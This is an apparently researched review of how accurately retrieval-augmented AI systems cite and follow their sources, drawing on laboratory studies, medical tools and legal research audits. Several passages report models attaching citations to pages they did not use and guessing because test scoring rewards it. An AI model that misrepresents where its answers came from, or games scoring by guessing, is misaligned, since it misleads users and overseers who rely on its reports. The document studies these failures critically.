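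Academic search tools, which draw on indexes of published papers, also sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it does not support. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, looked at tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit and tested 100 references. He concluded that the tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code rather than the model to verify each citation.

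It is unclear how much citation support has improved since 2023. The 74.5% precision that Liu, Zhang and Liang measured falls within the ranges from both 2026 audits, which were 39% to 77% for the leading companies' models in one and 55% to 88% in the other. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) also lists results from a 2025 benchmark of research tasks, where accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 test with 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity, it lists a top score of 65% for citation quality.

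These numbers show no clear trend, but the task has become much harder. An AI search engine in 2023 wrote a short answer from a few pages, while the agents in the 2026 audits write long reports after dozens of searches. The companies have since released stronger models, which may well cite more accurately. Measuring the improvement properly would require giving old and new models the same questions and using the same judge for both.

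### Correct citations to pages the model did not use

A citation can pass all of these tests and still misrepresent where the answer came from, because a model may answer from memory and then attach a page that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the page supports the statement. It calls the citation *faithful* if, in addition, the model retrieved the page and the page had a causal effect on the statement. This sense of "faithful" is stricter than the one used for answers, which doesn't depend on how the model arrived at them.

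The difference matters when an institution updates its pages. Suppose the clinic changes its leaflet from two doses to three. A chatbot that reads the leaflet will change its answer, but one that was answering "two doses" from memory may keep giving that answer and still cite the leaflet. An audit before the change would have found nothing wrong with either chatbot.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer with citations. They gave it real questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, and noted which phrases in its answers carried citations. They then added one of those phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase had no context there, so it supported nothing. If the model now cited the altered passage, it had probably matched the words without using the passage to find the answer.

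When the model gave the same phrase in its new answer, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

The researchers overstate their finding when they describe up to 57% of citations as "post-rationalized", meaning that the model looked for support after settling on an answer. The 57% is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, not how often ordinary citations arise this way. A passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" could also reasonably look like support for the answer. The 12% for random passages is clearer evidence and shows that the problem exists in at least one model from 2024.

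van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model for the cause. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, simple questions such as what the capital of Uganda is. They asked each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document, and told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. After each change they measured how strongly the model leaned towards opening a citation or ending the sentence.

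Many components contributed to the decision to cite. An early layer first detected that the same name, here "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question, and later layers combined this signal with others. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most important influences, although one would expect it to be if the model cited a page because it had found the answer there.

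When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the model components involved in citing, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, while the accuracy of its answers hardly changed. This suggests that partly separate processes determine what the model answers and whether it cites. The researchers did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how far these processes overlap.

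It is also uncertain whether larger models work this way. On questions that required several documents, the small model cited exactly the right ones in 0.1% of cases, or 2.4% with the components strengthened, so it was far worse at citing than the systems people use. If larger models do rely on matching names, they would have difficulty citing correctly from a specialised collection. Dozens of pages in a set of neurology guidelines may name the same drug, and matching the name would not identify which pages support a claim about the drug's dose.

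### What readers make of a trusted name

Readers seem to judge an answer partly by the reputation of its source. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK. Trust in an AI answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the source it cited, about 25% when they were neutral about the source, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it. The survey was part of a study by the Association of Online Publishers, whose members benefit if people believe their names make AI answers credible. The survey shows only a correlation, and people who trust newspapers may be more trusting in general.

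*Verified Misguidance* cites better evidence, from Ding and colleagues and from Miroyan and colleagues, that more citations make an answer seem more credible whether or not the citations support it. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, even random citations increased trust, and participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less than those who didn't.

If a respected name has the same effect, a vetted collection makes an unsupported claim more convincing. It also removes poor sources, which can warn readers that an answer may be unreliable. When asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models in *Verified Misguidance* reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's cited the National Institutes of Health accurately, while those from Perplexity and Google cited marketing blogs and misrepresented most of them. A careful reader could have noticed the blogs. In a closed system, misrepresented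 and accurately reported pages come from the same institution, so readers can't tell them apart by the name in the link.

The reader can still open the cited page, but checking it takes time and often expertise. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that people with health questions may lack the subject knowledge, the language or the database access to check a source, and that they are left to do so only after they have a convenient answer. Even doctors may check only where an answer comes from, and not whether the source supports it. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, some American and Dutch physicians described checking an answer by looking at how reliable its sources were, and said that the references gave them a sense of security. The clinic chatbot's claim that the vaccine is safe in pregnancy would pass that check, because the travel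 page it cites is the clinic's own.

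## Laboratory tests of why models depart from good sources, and what reduces it

If the clinic's chatbot finds the updated leaflet, which says three doses, but still answers "two", the model made the error while writing. The cause is hard to find in a working service because the documents, the questions and often the model keep changing. In a laboratory, researchers can change one fact in one document and see whether the answer changes with it.

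### When memory overrides the document

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed the usual way to test whether a model answers from a passage or from memory. They started with questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage, such as whom the United States fought in the First World War. Software then replaced the answer throughout the passage with a name of the same kind, such as "Taiwan" for "Germany". The faithful answer is now "Taiwan", and a model that still answers "Germany" has relied on its memory. The passage has to be false because a true one would give the same answer as the model's memory, and nobody could tell which the model had used.

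Longpre and colleagues calculated

memorization ratio = old answers ÷ (old answers + new answers).

If a model gives the old answer to 20 questions out of 100, the new answer to 50 and some other answer to 30, the ratio is 20 ÷ 70, or 29%. The ratio leaves out the 30 other answers, although they are unfaithful too.

The researchers tested T5, a family of Google models that predates ChatGPT. After training on real search questions, the models gave the old answer up to 20% of the time. After training on questions about news, they gave it up to 75% of the time. In both cases, they rarely gave the new answer to more than half of the questions, and the share of old answers rose with model size. The altered passages explain some of this. When the researchers read a sample, they found the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

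How a model learns to use passages greatly affects how often it departs from them. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found ratios below 3.6% on search questions and 8.5% on trivia for a model trained with many passages per question instead of one.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested chatbot models on 1,294 questions, each with one document that contained either the right value or an altered one. The 249 questions on drug doses came from UpToDate, the reference work behind Wolters Kluwer's chatbot. The table shows percentages and covers only cases where the document and the model's memory disagreed and one of them was right.

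| Model | Right document: followed it | Right document: kept wrong memory | Right document: gave another answer | False document: followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90 | 4 | 6 | 61 |
| Claude Opus | 90 | 4 | 6 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88 | 5 | 7 | 40 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86 | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84 | 6 | 10 | 63 |
| Llama-3 | 79 | 4 | 17 | 53 |

Even with a correct document in the prompt, the models failed to report what it said in 10% to 21% of cases. For five of the six models, answers from memory made up less than half of those failures. The rest were answers that came from neither the document nor memory.

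In general, the models followed a document less often the further its value lay from the answer they gave without it, and more often when they were unsure of that answer. For example, the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no document. It answered 30 when given the true page and 45 when the researchers changed the page to 45, but it went back to 20 when they changed the page to 12 or 300. This tendency helps protect against absurd errors on the web. In a vetted collection, however, a surprising value may be a real change in the guidelines, which is when an institution most needs the model to follow the page.

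More recent models follow a contradicting document almost every time if nothing else competes with it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and supplied one false sentence with each question. The first two columns of figures show how often the models followed the false sentence for the best-known third of the facts. The last column shows a separate test on 100 questions, in which the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge.

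| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Sentence shown after the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 54% | 51% |

The middle column matters for chatbots that take follow-up questions. Most of these models are less likely to accept a correction from a retrieved page if they have already answered from memory, which can happen when the search finds the relevant page only on the follow-up. But with a prompt instruction to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. Most builders of closed systems already include such an instruction.

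Instructing models to rely on the document solved the problem in tests on single sentences with one-word or one-name answers. The FACTS Grounding prompt also restricts models to the document, but people still rejected about a fifth of the longer responses. Direct conflicts with the model's memory probably account for few of those failures. A long answer gives a model many chances to add information that isn't in the document or to misread the document, and tests that swap a single fact don't measure either kind of error.

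### Training and decoding that favour the document

Training on altered passages is the most direct remedy, because a model can then score well only by reading the passage. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to T5's training, its reliance on memory became negligible, and its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets improved by 4% to 7%.

Ju and colleagues have since assembled 99,094 altered passages for this purpose, but they have not yet trained a model on them. The data has some visible flaws. Automatic replacement produced a man born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and a baseball team called the Amritsar White Sox. In another published example, the supposedly faithful answer is Sri Lanka, but the passage still names the Maldives. All 200 passages in the quality audit passed, but the audit sampled only one of the two source datasets, and this example comes from the other. (An AI agent carried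 out the research and drafted the paper under human supervision.)

Even a flawless set of examples with swapped names and dates would teach a model only one kind of faithfulness. It would not teach the model to keep a condition introduced by "unless" or to attribute a senator's opinion to that senator.

*Context-aware decoding*, which Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, requires no training. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word. With this method, the software calculates the probabilities twice, with and without the document in the prompt, and favours the words that the document made more likely:

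adjusted probability ∝ *p*(with) × [*p*(with) ÷ *p*(without)]^*α*

The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 100%, and *α* sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the clinic's chatbot is about to write the number of doses, only two words are possible, and *α* is 1:

| Next word | Without the leaflet | With the leaflet | Ratio | Before rescaling | Adjusted |
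|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.4 | 20% |
| three | 10% | 40% | 4 | 1.6 | 80% |

The new leaflet had made "three" four times as likely, but "two" was still more likely because of the model's training. The adjustment changes the answer to "three", but it roughly doubles the computation and requires the institution to have access to the model's probabilities, which providers of commercial models often restrict.

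Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested a more elaborate method of this type on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The strength of the adjustment varies from word to word and can turn negative, which favours the model's memory over the supplied text. The method compares five versions of the prompt, so it needs more computation than the simple one.

When the prompt asked for the document's answer, the method helped most on NQ-Swap, a set of real passages with swapped facts. The five models had followed these passages only 50% to 63% of the time, and the method raised this to between 59% and 81%. Most of them lost a point or two on ordinary questions, where the passage was correct. On CounterFact, which tests simple isolated facts, the models already followed the document at least 96% of the time. The near-perfect rates on single sentences therefore don't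 carry over to real passages, at least for open models of this size. (Part of the gap may come from passages that no longer make sense after the swap.)

A model that follows documents more closely also repeats more of their errors. When given a false document and told to give the true answer, the largest of the five models answered only 10% of CounterFact questions correctly, compared with 85% when it had no document. The decoding method, this time set to favour the model's memory, raised this to 75%. It also lowered the same model's scores by 0.6 to 4 points on questions that came with a correct passage.

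Vetting makes this choice easier. At the rates in the earlier worked example, a model that faithfully repeated everything would pass on ten false claims in a hundred from the web but only one from the vetted collection. An institution with sound documents can therefore safely tell its model to defer to them completely, which is one of the better remedies for synthesis errors but would be reckless on the open web.

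### Passages that do not contain the answer

Deferring to the documents does not give a model an answer when the documents lack one. A search can easily return such documents. *SURE-RAG* (2026) points out that a passage may name the right subject without stating the fact in question, or that a search may find only one of the two passages a question requires.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren and colleagues measured how much models guess when the documents they are given are insufficient. Google's Gemma gave wrong answers about 10% of the time with no documents and about 66% with insufficient ones. Jin and colleagues report that strong models also often failed to stay faithful to the material they were given in FaithEval, a 2025 benchmark that includes unanswerable questions.

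A later experiment, *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026), gave the opposite result. It ran a small version of Llama 3.1 on a laptop-class machine and instructed the model to answer only from the context and otherwise reply "Not enough information". Given three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. The table compares this result with the other conditions.

| What the model received | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
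|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 83.7% | 0% | 16.3% |
| Passages from a normal search | 77.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Off-topic passages | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Fasolino emphasises that the model's share of correct answers was about six percentage points higher with no passages than with a normal search. For example, it could name Colin Kaepernick's team, the San Francisco 49ers, from memory, but replied "Not enough information" when the search missed the relevant passage. However, retrieval also cut the share of wrong answers from 16% to 10%. A health agency might accept about six fewer correct answers per 100 questions in exchange for six fewer wrong ones, although the experiment is too small to establish either difference.

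Those 147 runs used only 37 different questions, so a true guessing rate of up to about 8% could have produced no guesses. The questions were about famous people and places. The prompt without passages also had different instructions, because the model had no context to answer from.

The two results are less contradictory than they look because the studies used different kinds of passages. Off-topic passages are easy to recognise as useless, but those in Joren and colleagues' study were often close to the subject. Fasolino's prompt also gave the model an exact phrase to use when the answer was missing. The Icelandic archive's prompt had a similar instruction, and that system also mostly declined to answer. Near misses are the greater danger for a vetted collection, because a search of a specialised archive will return pages about the wrong benefit or an older version of a drug.

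In Fasolino's main experiment, software altered names and numbers, or inserted a "not", in passages that the search had already found. With one altered passage, the model got 36% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong or left them unanswered, and with three it did so for 72%. It didn't usually repeat the planted falsehood. When all three passages were false, it abstained in 63% of its answers and gave the planted value in 15%. More than half of the answers that repeated a planted value also abstained, so an abstention doesn't show that the model detected a false document.

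### Rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess when they could decline because of the way developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and declining scores none, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing.

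They propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a model is told to answer only when it is more than 75% sure, a wrong answer should lose three points. An answer with probability *p* of being correct then scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. For any threshold *t*, the matching penalty is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

This argument applies to retrieval systems when the search fails, because a test that gives no credit for declining to answer still rewards guessing. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *ERA* that accurate retrieval reduces the problem, but that the problem remains when the documents are imperfect or missing.

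The argument is weaker when the answer is in the document. Kalai and colleagues show that models will make errors on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that appear only once in the training data, because no pattern would let a model work them out. A document that gives the birthday removes that difficulty. A reward for guessing also doesn't explain why a model would present a senator's opinion as fact, since the document leaves nothing to guess. It may explain some additions in long answers, if people who rate answers during training prefer fuller ones.

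Training can reward declining instead. Shin and colleagues sort questions by whether the model can answer from memory and whether the documents contain the answer, and train the model towards a different response in each case. An institution that promises to answer only from its collection would need to change one of their targets:

| Can the model answer from memory? | Is the answer in the documents? | Target in *ERA* | Target for a closed service |
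|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Answer | Answer |
| No | Yes | Answer | Answer |
| Yes | No | Answer from memory | Decline |
| No | No | Decline | Decline |

When neither source has the answer, Shin and colleagues train the model to prefer "I don't know" even over the correct answer, which could only be a lucky guess. In the third row, they want the model to ignore the useless documents and still answer the user. That is reasonable for a general assistant, but on a closed service it would produce an answer that no document in the collection supports. A model trained to help in this way may therefore be a worse choice for a vetted collection, even if it gives more correct answers overall.

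### Long or crowded evidence

Errors also persist when the search finds the right passage along with others. In *ClashEval*, Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to each question for GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Accuracy fell, and more answers matched neither the original document nor the model's memory. The extra documents also made the models less likely to adopt a false value from a bad source, but a vetted collection has few bad sources, so it benefits less from this protection. Onweller and colleagues similarly found in a citation audit that far fewer of a model's citations supported its claims after it had made many searches.

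Narrowing the evidence a model can use isn't enough by itself to keep its answers faithful. In *Beyond Alternative Text*, Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer (2026) describe a prototype they built at ETH Zurich that lets blind readers ask questions about scientific papers. A large model describes each figure once, in advance, and a much smaller model on the reader's computer then answers from about six short records.

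In one test, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters answered a question about a plot of two merging black holes. It had one record that put velocity on the left-hand axis and another that put separation on the right, but it swapped the axes. In another answer, a different small model wrote "three different reading orders" and then listed four. The models behind commercial chatbots are much larger and would probably get both right. But the evidence was correct, short and relevant, so neither better sources nor a better search would have prevented these errors.

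Selecting source text more precisely doesn't always produce better answers. Jin and colleagues used GPT-5 to pick out the supporting snippet from each set of passages, which raised the share of correct snippets from 83% to 99% on ordinary questions. To their surprise, the final answers didn't improve to match.

Narrowing can also cut out text that a model needs, whether to write an answer or to check one. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared a standard RAG system with a wiki that a language model had compiled from the same papers. At first, a judge model found support for 19% of the RAG system's cited claims and 40% of the wiki's. The researchers then discovered that their software had cut short the passages for almost all the RAG claims and none of the wiki's. With the full text, 57 of the 132 verdicts on RAG claims changed, and the RAG system had a higher share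 of supported claims than the wiki.

### Copying and recall inside the model

*ReDeEP*, a 2025 study by Sun, Zang and colleagues, examined two kinds of component inside models to find the source of such errors. Attention heads carry information from earlier text, including the retrieved documents, to the point where the model is writing. Feed-forward layers contribute much of what the model learned in training. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, unfaithful text appears when the heads that normally copy from the document lose its content, or when the feed-forward layers add so much material from training that it overwrites the document. The researchers' interventions confirmed that both were causes.

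This account explains how a model can go wrong even with a perfect document in its prompt. The document affects the answer only through the copying components, and the model also draws on remembered material, whether or not the document needs supplementing.

Other researchers have identified "context heads", which favour the document, and "memory heads", which favour what the model learned in training. But according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues found that the same heads can switch roles when the conflict between the two sources changes slightly. Builders may therefore be unable to steer a model reliably by turning one head up or down, and the effects of adjusting several don't simply add up.

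### Deleting unsupported claims

Because these remedies leave some errors in place, a system can check the finished answer and delete whatever fails. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a method that aims for a chosen level of reliability. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and the software gives each one a score:

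score = highest value, over all retrieved documents, of (similarity of question and document) × (similarity of claim and document).

The software then deletes every claim that scores below a cut-off. The researchers set the cut-off using a sample of answers whose claims are already labelled as supported or unsupported. They find the point at which the desired share of these answers, say 95%, would have no unsupported claims left.

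A test of this filter used two older models and three sets of 60 questions. Without the filter, between 56% and 76% of answers were fully supported. With a target of 95%, the figure rose to between 96% and 97%, but this counts empty answers as fully supported. Only 4% to 31% of the claims survived the filter, and between half and nine-tenths of the answers had nothing left in them.

The results for GPT-4o-mini show how little the surviving answers sometimes gained:

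| Question set | Target | Answers with any content left | Of these, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 65% | 70% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 10% | 72% |
| HotpotQA | 80% | 80% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 11% | 78% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 93% | 81% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48% | 95% |

On the first two sets, the stricter target left most answers empty and hardly improved the rest. A user who received an answer would still have had more than a one-in-five chance of reading an unsupported claim, even though the system was nominally set to 95%. This is probably because the score measures how similar a claim is to the source, not whether the source supports it. For example, "three doses" is almost as similar to a leaflet about two doses as "two doses" is.

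Rehman and Yeh used the same model to write the answers and label the claims, so some labels will be wrong. Their follow-up, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), includes a much newer model, GPT-6 Luna, in a system that decides when to search again. Stricter targets again gave better-supported answers but fewer claims and more empty responses.

A better verifier should delete fewer good claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that small entailment models consistently beat large language models that rated their confidence, while using a fraction of the computing power. It also found that the filters became unreliable when the retrieved text included distracting material or when new questions differed from those used to set the cut-off. Institutions should expect the problem with new questions, since they usually have to set the cut-off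 before they know what the public will ask.

Deleting a sentence can even make a faithful answer misleading. Suppose the clinic's chatbot writes that the vaccine is suitable for adults, and then that pregnant women should ask a doctor first. If the verifier wrongly rejects the second sentence, the remaining text is still fluent and supported by the source, but it is dangerous. A safer design would withhold the whole answer or send it to a person, though it would then answer even fewer questions.

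Simple rules avoid some of these drawbacks. Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer's prototype rejects any answer containing a number written in digits that appears in neither the question nor the evidence. This would catch "3 doses" if the leaflet had no 3 in it, but not if the leaflet mentioned a gap of 3 weeks or the model wrote "three doses". It also could not catch the swapped axes, because that answer introduced no new number.

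### Answers made only of quotations

Exact quotations are easier to check, because ordinary software can search the source for the same words. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) go further and restrict the system to passages copied from its documents, more than 114,000 research papers on language technology. The system cannot invent a quotation or add its own claims, and they call it "hallucination-free" in the paper's subtitle.

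The model still has to choose what to quote. To test this, the system's developers marked the relevant words in 100 pairs of questions and retrieved sections, then scored how well each model's selection matched theirs. The score combined the share of quoted words that were relevant with the share of relevant words that the model quoted. The best model, a small one the developers had trained for the task, scored 53.6 out of 100, and the best large language model scored 48.7.

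These scores are not error rates, since two careful readers may mark different words. The researchers cut one section from 4,700 characters to a single 92-character sentence, but kept three-quarters of another. The benchmark also has only 20 distinct questions, and 53 of its 100 sections were irrelevant, so a model could lose points for quoting anything from them. Even so, a system that never invents a word can easily give a reader the wrong passage.

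Listing excerpts reduces readability more than deletion does. A list of excerpts can't explain a technical guideline in plain language, or combine an income rule on one page with an exception on another. It suits a researcher or a lawyer, who will want to read the original anyway, better than a patient or someone applying for a benefit.

An exact quotation can also mislead by leaving something out, such as the name of the senator who made a claim. A system could quote a dose word for word from a leaflet but omit the next sentence, which gives a lower dose for children.

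## Evaluations of legal, medical and government tools built on closed collections

Few institutions limit their chatbots to listing excerpts. Legal publishers, a health project for Zanzibar and government bodies have built tools that write full answers from documents they control or have chosen. Testers have found errors in every tool described here, but they can only sometimes tell whether an error came from the search, the documents or the writing.

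### Legal research tools

Legal publishers made some of the strongest claims for retrieval. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, told lawyers that its assistant "does not make up facts" because it answers from reliable databases or not at all. A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cuts hallucinations in the company's Westlaw tool "to nearly zero". LexisNexis' *Ensuring Trusted Generative AI Responses with Retrieval Augmented Generation* recommends retrieval from original sources as the best defence, on the grounds that the retrieved data "supersedes" what the model learned in training. Laboratory tests show that retrieved data often overrides what the model learned, but not always.

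In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues report the first preregistered test of such tools. They publicly registered their 202 questions before running the test, so they could not pick questions they knew the tools would fail. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the paper in 2025, but the tests date from March to May 2024.

Eighty of the questions were general legal research, including some from bar exam preparation. The answers to another 70 depended on the place or date, such as whether courts in one region require employers to help a disabled employee who has trouble commuting. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise, including one that asked for a case in which a pedestrian was guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

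The researchers put the questions to three commercial tools. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large databases of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches a much narrower collection of about 90,000 guides and other resources, which more than 650 staff lawyers write and maintain. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 the same questions without retrieval and told it not to hedge unless necessary.

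The researchers graded each answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect, meaning that it contained any false information, or if it was correct but *misgrounded*, meaning that it cited a source for a key claim but misread the source or cited one that did not apply. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no citation for its key claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
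|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, no retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate because it seldom gave a complete answer. Although its collection was the most carefully curated of the three, when it did give a complete answer, it was wrong or misgrounded about as often as GPT-4 was from memory. Lexis+ AI's rate in that column was less than half of GPT-4's.

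Westlaw's rate is partly due to the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Longer answers contain more claims that can be wrong. The grading was fairly consistent. A fourth person, who graded a sample of 48 answers using only the written rules, agreed with the original grades on 85% of them.

### Real cases cited for things they do not hold

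According to one answer from Westlaw's tool, when a lender takes the collateral for a loan obtained by fraud, such as a house, this counts as returning "any part" of the money. The answer cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* as having established this. The case is real and deals with exactly this question, but the court decided the opposite. It held that the phrase refers to the property the banks lost, not the collateral.

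A lawyer who checked only that *Robers* exists would have found nothing wrong. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the case to find them. In another answer, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised users' ownership of what they create in the online game *Second Life*, but the court had only described an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game.

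The tools list the documents they retrieved, so the researchers could compare these with the answers and infer what caused each hallucination. The table shows how often each cause contributed to a hallucinated answer. The columns add up to more than 100% because some hallucinations had several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
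| The source did not apply (wrong court or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model made an error of reasoning or fact | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's errors arose most often while searching for documents, and those of Westlaw's tool while writing the answer. Multiplying the share of each tool's hallucinations that involved reasoning errors by its hallucination rate suggests that such errors affected about 20% of all answers from Westlaw's tool, 8% from Practical Law's and 5% from Lexis+ AI. A better collection would not have prevented these errors, but the estimates are rough because the researchers could see which documents the software had retrieved and not which passages had reached the model.

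Outdated documents are a special problem in law because legal databases have to keep overruled cases, which lawyers need. Vetting can therefore guarantee that a case is genuine but not that it is still good law. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI which standard applies to abortion regulations, it gave the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The error came largely from the source it cited, a real case that no court had overturned but that relied on the old test.

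Ask Practical Law AI gave the same wrong answer for a different reason. All three articles it cited discuss the Supreme Court's reversal, and one has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. The tool's documents were up to date, so this was a synthesis error.

Filtering out bad citations can make errors harder to catch. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the answer, and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as no longer good law. If so, the filter leaves the bad law in the answer and removes the link that would have shown a lawyer the warning flag.

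### The vendors' replies, and later tests

After the tests, LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool and said it had promised "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucination. Even the narrower claim that the cited cases are real may have been too strong, because Magesh and colleagues cite a 2024 account of Lexis+ AI citing cases from 2025. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times and granted it only after they published their first results. One of its executives has used "hallucination" only for invented cases and laws, while another has used it for any plausible response that is completely false.

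The questions were deliberately hard, so the results don't show how often the tools fail in everyday work. They do refute the claim that retrieval from a legal database had solved the problem by 2024. For Lexis+ AI, the comparison with GPT-4 supports the weaker claim that retrieval reduces the problem. But GPT-4 had no retrieval, so the comparison doesn't show that a closed database does better than the open web.

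A later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* from October 2025, comes closer to that comparison. It tested three specialist legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 questions about American law. An answer counted as accurate if it was substantively correct and had no incorrect elements. According to a press release on Business Wire, Alexi scored 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* adds that all four products beat the lawyers overall but struggled with questions that covered several jurisdictions.

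By this measure, a specialist legal tool still failed on about one question in five in late 2025. The lawyers failed on more than one in four, which suggests that the questions were hard or the marking was strict. Comparing the 20% with Lexis+ AI's 17% doesn't show whether legal tools got better or worse, because the questions, rules and products all differ.

*Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (LawNext, 2025) reports that the specialist legal tools were only slightly more accurate than ChatGPT, if at all. They did better on authoritativeness, which measures how well an answer's sources support it. According to its press release, Alexi had an 8% advantage over ChatGPT in citing valid primary law. The legal databases therefore seem to have improved the citations more than the answers. The legal tools sometimes failed to answer because they could not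 find the right documents, though they usually explained this to the user.

None of the market leaders appears in the test, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then withheld its results. A vendor is more likely to withhold a bad score than a good one, so the published scores may make legal tools look better than they are. The scores also don't show whether Lexis or Westlaw has improved since 2024, though both probably have, because the underlying models have become far more capable.

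### A clinical assistant for midwives in Zanzibar

The errors a model makes when writing an answer are much easier to see in the medical project MAM-AI, because its developer controlled every part of the system. The project, which Ren also used to compare automatic judges with physicians, is an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, where internet connections are unreliable. It runs entirely on an Android phone or tablet. The software searches 87 guideline documents from bodies such as the World Health Organization, puts the three best passages in the prompt, and has a small language model write an answer with citations.

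To test answer writing separately from search, Ren gave each model passages that an earlier assessment had rated as highly relevant. Every model answered the same 2,989 questions with the same passages. Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations, checked every answer, and GPT-5 then reviewed the flagged answers and sorted them by type of failure. Answers counted as unfaithful only if they contradicted the passages or added unsupported claims.

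Gemma 4 and Gemma 3n are small Google models that fit on a phone, while Qwen3.5 is about a hundred times larger and needs a server. The table shows the number of answers.

| Model and prompt | Contradictions | Unsupported additions | Flagged refusals | Unfaithful, of 2,989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original prompt | 51 | 28 | 27 | 79 (2.6%) |
| Gemma 4, new prompt | 44 | 55 | 7 | 99 (3.3%) |
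| Gemma 3n, original prompt | 91 | 96 | 14 | 187 (6.3%) |
| Gemma 3n, new prompt | 88 | 105 | 103 | 193 (6.5%) |
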